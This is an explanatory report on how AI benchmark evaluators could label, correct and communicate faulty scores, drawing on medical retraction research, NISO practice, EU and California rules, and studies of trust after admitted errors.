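### How retracted trials changed medical conclusions

In the VITALITY study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had used their data. These reviews contained 4,095 suitable meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. The team first recalculated each meta-analysis with its original data to check that they could reproduce the published result. They reproduced 3,902, then recalculated those without the retracted trials.

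| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| The effect reversed direction | 8.4% (6.8–10.1%) |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% (14.2–17.9%) |
| Both of these | 3.9% (2.5–5.2%) |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% (13.5–17.9%) |

The odds that the effect would reverse were 2.6 times as high in meta-analyses with ten trials as in those with twenty or more. In 5% of the 4,095 meta-analyses, journals had retracted every trial.

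Xu and colleagues then found 157 clinical guidelines and similar documents that drew on the 68 most badly affected reviews. They probably missed some, because they searched only for guidelines in English. The recommendations in these documents are not necessarily wrong. Xu and colleagues give the example of an anaesthesia guideline that cited a review whose finding on nausea had reversed, but did not use that finding. Their average of about three contaminated reviews per retracted trial leaves out the 1,018 trials that no review in the study had used, so the average for all retracted trials would be lower.

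Other studies disagree about how much retracted data changes results. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* describes one study in which removing the data made no significant difference to a sample of meta-analyses, and another in which it changed the results of more than half of 22. VITALITY is much larger than the second study, and its estimates are a reasonable guide for medicine, but they can't be used to predict how often a faulty benchmark would overturn a conclusion about AI.

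About 38% of the reviews came out after a journal had already retracted at least one of their trials, so a clear label might have warned their authors. The other 62% came out before any retraction, so someone would have had to tell their authors later. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction. An evaluator therefore needs to label an old score for future readers and contact the people who have already used it.

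### NISO's steps, applied to AI results

The steps below come from NISO's recommended practice for retracted articles. The version of each step for AI evaluations is a proposal. It should also cover corrections, the notices evaluators will need most often.

When a journal article is retracted, the publisher puts "RETRACTED:" in front of its title. The colon separates the label from the title, which could itself begin with the word "Retracted". The publisher also adds the label to downloadable citations, and a watermark and the retraction date to the PDF. A benchmark score has no title, and people often copy only the number, so the label should be in the same leaderboard cell as the score, as in "RETRACTED: 76.0%". It should also appear inside any chart that people can save as an image.

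Next, the publisher links the article and the notice to each other, preferably at the top of each page. A notice that covers many articles should link to all of them. On a leaderboard, the notice and each affected score should link to each other. The notice must also be free to read, even if the article is not. A company that sells detailed evaluation reports should likewise publish its corrections outside the paywall.

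The publisher then records the retraction in metadata that software can read. Carpenter (2024), in *What To Do Once the Paper is Retracted*, explains that reference managers could use this metadata to check every paper cited in a manuscript and flag the retracted ones before publication. Some already do, but publishers don't supply the data consistently. Similarly, a script that calculates an AI index could check the status of each score before every update.

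NISO sorts the metadata into three tiers. Of the 23 items it lists for the retracted article, 8 are essential, 14 are essential if available and 1 is recommended. Of the 20 items for the notice, 8 are essential, 2 are essential if available and 10 are recommended.

| Tier | Examples from NISO | Proposed items for an AI result |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Title, publication date, link between article and notice | Model, benchmark version, status, date of status, link to notice |
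| Essential if available | Permanent identifiers, authors' institutions | Corrected score, date the fault began |
| Recommended | Reason for the retraction, author of the notice | Cause of the fault, contact person |

NISO recommends but does not require giving the reason for a retraction, because publishers may not be legally free to share it. It warns that both people and machines may interpret the absence of a tag such as "misconduct" to mean that there is no such concern.

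The same misunderstanding is likely with benchmark scores. If an evaluator marks only its faulty scores, an unmarked score could be one that was checked and found sound or one that nobody has checked. Every score should therefore have a status. Five statuses would be enough for most purposes: not checked, no known fault, under review, corrected and retracted. Each status needs a date, because a score marked "no known fault" in January could be affected by a bug reported in March.

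Here is a short record for model A's old score in the invented coding benchmark:

```json
{
  "result_id": "coding-benchmark-1.0-model-A",
  "score": null,
  "status": "retracted",
  "status_date": "2026-04-17",
  "retracted_score": 76.0,
  "replaced_by": "coding-benchmark-1.1-model-A",
  "replacement_score": 81.0,
  "first_warning": "2026-03-12",
  "notice_id": "coding-benchmark-notice-1",
  "reason": "Tests required function names missing from the instructions"
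}
```

The record leaves the "score" field empty and moves the old number to "retracted_score", because many scripts read only the score. With the field empty, such a script will stop or show a gap, which someone will probably notice. If the evaluator had only added a status, the script would have kept using 76.0. The new result has its own identifier, as NISO recommends for an article that a journal retracts and republishes.

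### Where old scores survive

An evaluator can edit its own leaderboard, but it has to persuade other people to change nearly everything else.

| Where the score appears | Who can change it | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | The evaluator | Label the old score and show the new one beside it |
| Developer's model report | The developer | Add a dated note beside the score and issue a new version |
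| Index that combines benchmarks | The index's maintainer | Recalculate the index and mark its earlier editions |
| Research paper | The authors and the journal | Check whether the conclusions depend on the score, and correct the paper if they do |
| Safety decision | The developer or regulator | Review the decision and record the outcome |

Model reports need particular attention because developers usually include their rivals' scores. A wrong score for one model may appear in several companies' reports, and some of those companies may benefit from leaving it there. The evaluator should send them all the same message and publish a list of the reports it knows contain the old score.

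Maintainers of indices can borrow a method from medicine. *School food environment interventions for health and sustainability*, the plan for a systematic review, sets out in advance how the reviewers will handle studies that are retracted, corrected or questioned. They will exclude a study after a retraction, use the corrected version after an erratum, and decide case by case after an expression of concern. They will also repeat their search for such notices shortly before publication. Maintainers could publish almost identical rules for their indices. It is harder for them to favour a model if they set the rules before anyone knows which models would gain.

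If an index is a plain average of k benchmarks, an error of e points in one of them moves a model's index score by e/k. The bug in the coding benchmark lowered model B's score by 9.2 points, so it would lower the model's score on an index of four benchmarks by 2.3 points and on an index of twenty by about 0.5. Maintainers have to recalculate the whole index if it weights its benchmarks unequally or fits a statistical model to them.

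### Whom to tell first

Under NISO's practice, the publisher notifies the databases and archives that received the article. It also makes reasonable efforts to show the notice to the authors before publication and to inform repositories that hold related data. Where feasible, it tells the people responsible for work that relies heavily on the article, such as a meta-analysis. It considers whether to tell others, including reviewers, funders and the people who raised the concern. Recipients decide what to do about their own work.

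NISO doesn't rank these groups by urgency. An evaluator should, because some people could act on a wrong score within hours. A sensible order would be:

1. **People making a safety decision with the score**, at a developer or a regulator, on the day the evaluator finds the report of a fault credible.
2. **Other evaluators who use the same faulty software**, within a day or two, and privately if the details could be misused.
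3. **Indices and websites that import the scores**, at the moment the public warning appears.
4. **Developers that quoted the score in a model report**, on the same day as the warning.
5. **Authors of papers that used the score**, with the warning if they are still writing and with the corrected figures if they have published.
6. **Archives, funders and journalists who covered the result**, with the final notice.

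The evaluator should tell the person who reported the fault about each decision as it is made. People who receive an early warning should not be able to delay the public warning.

The message should name the exact score and where the recipient used it, then give the corrected score or the limits on it. "The 76.0% in your March safety report is wrong, and the correct figure is 81.0%" is harder to ignore than "We have updated our benchmark" because the recipient knows what to look up. Some recipients will still have changed jobs, and others won't have time to redo their analysis. The evaluator can keep a public list of known uses and note which ones their owners have corrected, so that readers don't have to depend on a reply.

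An evaluator can't contact people it doesn't know about. To reach more of the people who rely on its results, it can let users subscribe to corrections when they download the benchmark or its scores.

### Keeping the old score visible

Deleting a wrong score stops people from copying it again, but it also makes it impossible for outsiders to work out how large the error was. A reader who finds "76.0%" in an old report and searches for it would find nothing, and could reasonably conclude that the report's number was made up.

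Even when a publisher has to remove the text of a retracted article, NISO wants it to leave a "tombstone" page with the title, the authors and an explanation. If an evaluator's published transcripts turned out to contain private data or instructions for a cyberattack, the evaluator could similarly take them down and leave the score, the benchmark version and the reason for the removal.

One argument for making old results harder to find is that fewer people will come across them. Some publishers hide the web version of a retracted article and leave only the PDF, in some cases for this reason. NISO leaves the effects of this practice to future work. A leaderboard can avoid most of the problem by showing only current scores by default, with a clearly visible option to show retracted ones. Direct links to an old score should still work, and should open a page with the label and the new score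 at the top.

The label has to describe what is wrong with the result. Epoch AI put the word "old" in the title of its page for the first version of FrontierMath. From that word, readers can tell that a newer version exists but not that the earlier one was faulty. Colour and strikethrough are also poor substitutes for words, because they can disappear when someone copies the table, and a screen reader may not announce them.

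Interim warnings need a different mark. NISO advises against changing an article's title for an expression of concern, but recommends a prominent link to the notice. If the journal later retracts the article, readers should be able to see both notices in date order. Similarly, a score's label could change from "under review" to "corrected", with both dates shown. If the concern proves unfounded, the history should show that too.

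Old benchmarks can also lose their maintainers. NISO acknowledges that when a journal closes and nobody remains accountable for it, there may be no way to issue a notice. Academic groups that publish a benchmark could prevent this by naming a successor, such as a university library or the site that hosts the files, and giving it permission to add a warning.

### Does the law require an update?

In the EU, a developer may have to update its report on a model when an evaluation proves wrong. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter (European Commission, 2025) covers models that could cause large-scale harm. A signatory has to write a Model Report that explains why it considers a model's risks acceptable and includes all the evaluation results relevant to those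 risks. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

Under Measure 7.6, "Signatories will update their Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe" that their justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Such grounds include a development that undermines the "external validity" of the evaluations, which is how well their results apply outside the test, or other reasons to think that the risk assessment is "materially inaccurate". Most evaluation bugs would fit the second description better, since a broken grader gives the wrong result even within the test.

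The word "materially" sets a high threshold. Suppose a developer justified a release by reporting that its model passed 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, below the developer's own limit of 30%. If regrading raises the score to 21%, the justification still holds and Measure 7.6 probably doesn't require an update. If regrading raises it to 34%, the developer has to update its report.

The update must include a version number, a date, and a changelog that explains what changed and why. The developer should complete it within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem, and give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of confirming it. If the Office believes that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can take up to 15 business days, provided it sends an interim report without delay. This resembles a journal correction, except that the developer's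 duty is to inform the regulator, and people who read the original score may not be told about the change.

The Code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples could help the Office find bugs. If a visible fault affects 10% of tasks, five samples have about a 41% chance of including at least one affected task (1 − 0.9⁵).

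Signing the Code is optional, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53 appears to contain no comparable duty to correct a published evaluation. The governor signed this law on frontier AI, the most advanced models, in September 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). It requires large developers to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose any involvement of outside evaluators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). They must also review their safety framework every year and update it if necessary (ZwillGen). But a framework describes how a company tests its models and need not include a particular score.

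The law does prohibit "materially false or misleading statements" about catastrophic risk. DLA Piper (2025) notes an exception for a statement "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The exception would probably cover a developer that published a wrong score without knowing of the bug. The developer's defence would be much weaker if it repeated the score after the evaluator told it about the error. It is less clear whether it could simply leave the old report online.

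Both sets of rules apply to developers, so an independent evaluator could stay silent about its own bug without breaking either. Telling a developer about the bug could still have legal consequences, because the message may give a signatory of the EU Code "reasonable grounds" to update its report and make it harder for a company in California to claim good faith. The evaluator should therefore date the message, address it to a named person and keep a copy. It could also go further than the law and make corrections a condition of using its scores. For example, a contract might require any developer that quotes a result in a model report to add a note within ten working days of a correction, however small the change.

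## How disclosure affects trust in the evaluator

Whether an independent evaluator discloses a bug depends partly on how it expects the admission to affect its reputation. Researchers have studied how admitting errors affects the reputations of scientists and news organisations, but apparently not yet those of AI evaluators. The studies consistently find that denying an error harms reputation more than admitting it, but their results differ on whether admitting an error is worse than having nobody notice it.

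### Citations to a scientist's other work

Researchers who lose confidence in a scientist after a retraction may stop citing that scientist's earlier papers, including the sound ones. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, measured this effect across all disciplines. They took 667 retracted papers whose authors had no other retractions, and traced 45,039 earlier papers by the same authors. They matched each earlier paper with two others from the same field and year that had been cited about as often up to the retraction, then compared their citations afterwards.

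The authors' earlier papers received 6.9% fewer citations a year than the matched papers when someone else had reported the problem, but had no significant loss when the authors had reported it themselves. The retracted papers lost more than 80% of their citations whoever reported the problem, so self-reporting was associated with protection for the authors' other work but not for the retracted paper.

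The 6.9% loss applied to about 26 earlier papers per author. Together, those papers lost 2.4 citations a year, almost as many as the 2.9 that the retracted paper lost. An evaluator with a dozen benchmarks could lose more from general doubt about its work than from the withdrawal of one score.

The study doesn't prove that self-reporting protects anyone, because authors choose whether to report. Only 22% of the retractions in the database were self-reported, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that these may have involved more innocent errors. Most retractions result from misconduct, according to American Scientist's *Retraction Reactions*, and people who fake data rarely report themselves. The 6.9% may therefore be largely a penalty for fraud.

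The penalty is also less certain than one study makes it look. *Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations* reports no significant fall in citations for scholars accused of scientific misconduct. Their unretracted papers received an estimated 1.8 fewer citations a year, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

### How people judge scientists who admit they were wrong

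Experiments avoid self-selection because the researchers decide at random who reads about an admission. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to reproduce a finding. In this scenario, the original scientist then posted online either that the finding now looked wrong or that it still looked right. Some participants imagined that the finding was their own, and others that it was someone else's.

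Participants rated the damage to the scientist's reputation from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more damage. Those judging someone else's work gave an average rating of 2.09 after an admission and 2.38 after a refusal, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Those imagining their own work expected much more damage, with an average rating of 2.87, compared with 2.24 among those judging someone else's.

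Fetterman and Sassenberg concluded that scientists overestimate how badly others will think of them. But one group predicted what "other scientists" would think, while the other described what they would think themselves, and people may overestimate how forgiving they are. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* draws a narrower conclusion from the same data, that researchers worry about their reputations. The experiment also had no group in which the finding held up, so it can't show how much being wrong harms a scientist's reputation.

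In *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) asked 4,786 US adults to give a baseline rating of a "Researcher X" who had published an interesting result, and then to rate X again after each of eight possible follow-up scenarios. In one, X repeated the study, failed to get the same result and published the failure. Ratings of X's ability rose by 0.26 standard deviations and ratings of X's ethics by 0.44, although people had less faith in the result. If X dismissed the failure, both ratings fell by about 0.3. Samples of 428 undergraduates and 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers.

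X did worst by publishing the result and moving on to other questions without checking it, which lowered ability ratings by 0.50 and ethics ratings by 0.40. An evaluator that releases a benchmark and never audits it again does much the same.

Evaluators may see smaller gains than these. Participants knew nothing else about X, and they rated the sequels one after another, which made the contrast between good and bad conduct easy to see. A failed replication can also happen without anyone making a mistake, but if an evaluator reports that it pasted the wrong number into a table, readers know that someone was careless.

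Trust in someone who admits an error seems to depend partly on whether the error looks careless. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, describe an earlier study in which readers rated a science blogger who admitted an error higher on integrity but lower on expertise. In their first experiment, 337 German speakers read an interview with an invented psychologist, who either doubted one of his old studies in light of his current knowledge of methods or said that it had no weaknesses. Readers thought the psychologist who expressed doubts was more honest and no less expert. Altenmüller and colleagues suggest that his doubts showed he had learned something, whereas the blogger appeared to be correcting a slip that could happen again.

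Their second experiment added a group in which the psychologist expressed no view about his earlier findings. The 288 readers in this part rated him from 1 to 6:

| What the psychologist said about his findings | Integrity and benevolence | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| He had some doubts | 5.00 | 5.14 |
| Nothing either way | 4.79 | 5.10 |
| He had no doubts | 4.23 | 4.56 |

The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant, so self-criticism raised trust in him little, if at all. Expressing complete confidence lowered it considerably.

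### What a retraction costs a news organisation

Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) found in *The Corrections Dilemma* that admitting an error can reduce trust. They showed 2,862 Americans an imitation Twitter feed with a post from CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, about a man who had left Toronto to become an ISIS executioner. CBC had retracted its real reporting on him. Participants then saw a second feed in which CBC retracted the story, an outsider questioned it, both happened, or neither did.

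The retraction greatly reduced belief in the story. Among people who saw no correction, 63.3% rated the claim that a Canadian had become an ISIS executioner as at least somewhat accurate. The share was 53.2% among those who saw an outsider question the story and 19.0% among those who saw CBC retract it. But the retraction also lowered trust in CBC by 0.11 points on a four-point scale, equivalent to one reader in nine lowering their rating by a point. The accuracy of people's beliefs rose by 0.91 standard deviations, while trust fell by 0.12.

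Trust in CBC fell by 0.06 points when the outsider questioned its story, and by a further 0.08 to 0.11 points when CBC also retracted it. Retracting the story before the outsider questioned it gave CBC no measurable advantage. A broadcaster that cared only about trust would have done best in this experiment by saying nothing, even after someone had publicly questioned its story.

However, the outsider was a weak critic who asked why CBC had relied on such a source but did not prove the story false. A user who posts a benchmark question beside its wrong answer key gives much stronger evidence of an error, and an evaluator that ignored the post could lose far more than 0.06 points. Freitag and colleagues suggest testing an outsider who says outright that the story is false.

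People who correct someone else's errors can also become less trusted. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two experiments in Chile, with 1,472 participants, in which political fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate but also made them trust the news less. After a related study of journalists, the researchers suggested giving more detail and avoiding dramatic "debunking" language, according to PsyPost. The same advice could help outside groups that audit benchmarks, although nobody has tested it on them.

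### Why the studies disagree

The studies compare admissions with different alternatives, which explains much of the disagreement.

| Study | Alternative to admitting the error | Result of admitting it |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Someone else reports it | No significant loss of citations to earlier work, against 6.9% a year |
| Fetterman and Sassenberg | Standing by the finding | Less damage to reputation |
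| Altenmüller and colleagues, second experiment | Denying any doubt | Higher trust |
| Altenmüller and colleagues, second experiment | Saying nothing | No clear difference |
| Ebersole and colleagues | No further news about the result | Higher ratings for ability and ethics |
| Freitag and colleagues | No news of an error | Slightly lower trust |

In the first three rows, admitting an error had a better outcome than denying it or leaving someone else to report it. The results conflict only when the alternative is that readers hear nothing about the error. Evaluators face this choice between disclosure and silence when they find a bug that nobody else has noticed.

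The seriousness of the error probably explains some of the remaining conflict between these experiments. CBC had to admit that its reporting fell short of its standards, while Researcher X reported a disappointing result. None of the experiments varied only the seriousness of an error, so they can't show how quickly the loss of trust grows as errors become more serious. An earlier Swedish experiment, described by Freitag and colleagues, tested a trivial correction to the cost of a water park. Readers trusted the corrected article no more than an uncorrected one.

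How much people trusted the source beforehand also matters. In the CBC experiment, people who trusted the media most lost the most trust. They had more to lose, and they may also have been more surprised. In an experiment on news stories about problems in science, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found small losses of trust overall. Among people who already trusted science, those who thought the stories were typical were more likely to believe that science corrects itself, while among people with less trust, those who thought so were less likely to believe it.

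Abhari and Horvát (2025), in *They Only Silence the Truth*, analysed tweets about two retracted COVID-19 papers and warn that distrustful readers may see a retraction as censorship. An evaluator is most likely to get this reaction from supporters of a model that drops in the ranking. Publishing the regraded outputs would at least let them check the new score.

Timing is the hardest difference to resolve. The experiments measured trust within minutes, while Lu and colleagues followed citations for years. When someone else had reported the problem, the citation loss to a scientist's earlier papers grew from 4.7% in the first two years to 12.5% after five or more. A survey taken on the day the problem was exposed would miss most of that loss. The small drop in trust in CBC might equally have disappeared within a week.

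Disclosing an error is better for an evaluator's reputation when S < qE, where S is the loss of trust from disclosure, E is the loss if an outsider exposes the error, and q is the chance of exposure. In the CBC experiment, S was 0.11 and E was 0.06, so disclosure would be worse even if exposure were certain. If exposure reduced trust four times as much as disclosure, disclosure would be better whenever the chance of exposure was above 25%.

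That chance is high for a public benchmark, which anyone can inspect, and much lower for a private one. Evaluators with private tasks therefore have the weakest selfish reason to disclose errors, even though their readers are the least likely to find out otherwise. An outside reviewer with access to the tasks would raise q. The inequality leaves out the harm to people who rely on the wrong score, which is the main reason to disclose.

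### Does it help to promise improvements?

Altenmüller and colleagues also tested how readers respond when a researcher promises to adopt reforms, such as publishing data and registering plans in advance. On average, 322 readers rated the credibility of the researcher's future work at 4.31 out of 6 if he promised reforms, 3.76 if he was undecided and 3.46 if he refused. The benefit was clearer than that of self-criticism. In their first experiment, however, a promise to apply "some" reforms worked as well as a promise to apply "many".

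Methner, Dahme and Menzel (2023), in *The “Replication Crisis” and Trust in Psychological Science*, studied trust in a whole field. Two earlier research groups had people read texts of 160 to 307 words about psychology's failed replications and then its reforms, and found that reading about the reforms didn't restore trust. Methner and colleagues suspected the texts were too short, so they showed 390 people a video instead. Half saw a version of about seven and a half minutes on the failures and their causes, and the other half saw a longer version that also covered the reforms.

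The longer version raised trust in psychologists by 0.26 standard deviations. On a seven-point scale, trust in current findings rose from 5.0 to 5.3, while trust in findings from before the crisis fell from 4.4 to 3.7. An evaluator that has repaired a benchmark should want a similar shift, with readers trusting the new scores more and the old ones less. Every group in the experiment heard about the failures, so it doesn't show whether the reforms restored all the trust lost because of them.

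These results are a reason for evaluators to fill in the optional field on preventing a repeat, and to make the promise specific enough to check. "We will improve our quality control" would probably please readers, but nobody could later tell whether the evaluator had done it. Readers could ask whether the evaluator had kept a promise like the one in the sample notice, that a programmer will attempt each new task before release.

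Journalists are unlikely to explain on their own how an error was found or how to avoid similar ones. *Improving the Correction and Retraction Process and Communication about It* (Jamieson, 2025) presents an analysis of 234 news items about three retracted papers. Of these, 92% gave the reason for the retraction, 38% explained how the error was found, and 3% described steps to avoid similar errors. Jamieson points out that COPE's 2019 list of what a retraction notice should contain doesn't include how the error was caught or remedied. A journalist working from a notice that follows this list will have little to report except the failure.

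Some readers will not understand the word "retraction". In *Enable people to identify science news based on retracted articles* (2023), 13 of 44 participants did not know the word, and another 21 knew it but could not define it for a scientific paper. After a tutorial of about five minutes, most felt they understood it. A notice for the general public should therefore begin with something like "Please stop using this score", with the formal label beside it.

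### The late disclosure about FrontierMath

The best-documented case of an AI evaluator admitting it had not been open enough involves funding and access rather than an evaluation bug. OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI to write 300 problems for FrontierMath. OpenAI owned the problems and could see both them and their solutions, apart from a planned holdout set. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

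When OpenAI finally allowed Epoch AI to reveal their partnership, Epoch AI updated its paper and announced the partnership, but did not say who owned the problems or who could see the answers. It disclosed this in a second statement, after contributors, researchers and members of the public had raised concerns. Disclosing in two stages probably damaged trust more than one full statement would have, because readers who had accepted the first account then learned that it had left out the most important part.

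In its second statement, Epoch AI acknowledged that its contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying for the work. It could easily have avoided this admission, which meant it could not blame OpenAI for the mathematicians' ignorance. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, to disclose both publicly, and to contact the existing contributors individually. It was also finalising a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

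The statement did not end the criticism. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini had solved 32% of FrontierMath using a programming tool, while Epoch AI measured 11% in its own test. Epoch AI suggested several innocent explanations, including better internal software and more computing time. One mathematician who had contributed problems found the gap exhausting to interpret and thought OpenAI was probably tuning its models to the benchmark, at least indirectly. He added that results on the held-out problems did not seem to be public.

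Epoch AI could answer that kind of suspicion only with data. It later compared GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on shared and held-out problems. The comparison did not settle the matter, but it let outsiders see how Epoch AI had used the holdout set it had promised.

In a 2019 survey of 1,253 US adults, 63% said that scientists' disclosure of their funders matters when deciding whether to believe a finding (Jamieson, McNutt and colleagues, 2019, *Signaling the trustworthiness of science*). Only 7% of the people contacted took part, so the exact percentage is doubtful.

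How much trust Epoch AI lost can't be determined from the case, because nobody measured it before and after. No one appears to have surveyed readers about METR's correction of March 2026 or Epoch AI's repair of FrontierMath that June, either. Continued use of their results would be weak evidence of trust, since a reader with doubts may have no better test to use.

### When the most careful evaluator looks worst

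Readers' trust in an evaluator can move in the opposite direction from its trustworthiness, which is how much it deserves that trust. For example, an evaluator can lose trust by finding and correcting its own mistakes, or gain trust by making a vague promise of reform.

Suppose two evaluators each maintain a benchmark of 1,000 tasks. The first has 40 faulty tasks and finds and reports 36. The second has 80 and reports five. A reader who counts the notices will prefer the second evaluator, even though it still has 75 faulty tasks in use and the first has four. Counting errata is a misleading way to compare journals for the same reason.

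A better figure is the number of faults that probably remain, which an evaluator can estimate with a method biologists use to count animals. Two people review every task independently. Suppose the first finds 30 faults, the second finds 24, and 18 of these were found by both. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer found about 60% of all the faults, there are about 24/0.6 = 40 in total. Together the two found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so about four remain.

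This estimate is usually too low, because some faults are hard for everyone to spot. Two AI reviewers built on the same model would be especially likely to miss the same ones. The estimate still lets readers compare evaluators more fairly than a count of notices does, and evaluators who search hard for faults benefit from it. The evaluator should publish it with the number of tasks reviewed and the names of the reviewers.

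Jamieson and colleagues argue that a good signal of trustworthiness is hard to fake and comes from a source without a conflict of interest. An evaluator's estimate of its own remaining faults meets neither condition unless someone else can check it. One outside group could audit every major benchmark by the same method, so that no evaluator would look bad just because it alone had searched for errors. Epoch AI's Benchmark Reviews could become such an audit, though a different group would have to review Epoch AI's own benchmarks.

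Different terms might also reduce the penalty for honesty. "Retraction" covers both honest error and misconduct, so Jamieson and colleagues mention "voluntary withdrawal" as a possible name for cases where authors withdraw a paper over an honest mistake. Evaluators could add "self-reported" to a notice's title. But an evaluator that knew an outsider was about to publish the error could rush out a notice and claim the same credit, so the label is meaningful only if the notice also gives the date of the first report and names whoever made it.

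### An experiment on evaluators

A study of evaluators should recruit people who use benchmark scores at work, such as software developers and officials who buy AI systems. Each participant would read an invented evaluator's leaderboard, rate the evaluator, and choose a model for a described job. The researchers would then assign participants at random to one of five groups:

1. They hear nothing about an error.
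2. The evaluator reports an error in a full notice, with old and new scores.
3. The evaluator reports the same error in a vague notice.
4. An outsider proves the error, and the evaluator admits it.
5. An outsider proves the error, and the evaluator defends its score.

All participants would then rate the evaluator again and could change their choice of model. They would receive a small payment if they picked the model with the best corrected score, so their choices would show whether they had understood the notice, which studies of retraction notices have not measured. They would also decide whether to rely on the evaluator's next leaderboard. The researchers would repeat the questions two months later to see whether any loss of trust had lasted.

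To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss as small as CBC's 0.12 standard deviations, the study would need about 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/0.12², or 1,090 people in each group. Measuring trust beforehand as well would cut this by about half, to roughly 560 per group and 2,800 in all, if the first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.7. Finding that many professionals would be difficult. About 90 per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.3, which is closer to the effects that Ebersole and colleagues reported.

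The study should also test whether notices help people judge which evaluators deserve their trust. Half of the participants who read the full notice would learn that the evaluator had since audited its whole benchmark, and the other half that it had checked only the task someone complained about. If trust rose equally in both halves, the notice would improve the evaluator's reputation without helping readers judge the quality of its work. Detecting a difference between the halves would take a larger sample.

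Readers have no history with an invented evaluator, so a real one should also try a version of the experiment. An evaluator with a mailing list could send its next correction to every subscriber, but include an explanation of how it found the error and what it would do differently for only a randomly chosen group. It could then compare how many people in each group opened the corrected scores and how many were still subscribed six months later. Every subscriber would receive the corrected scores, so the experiment would not leave anyone relying on a wrong one.
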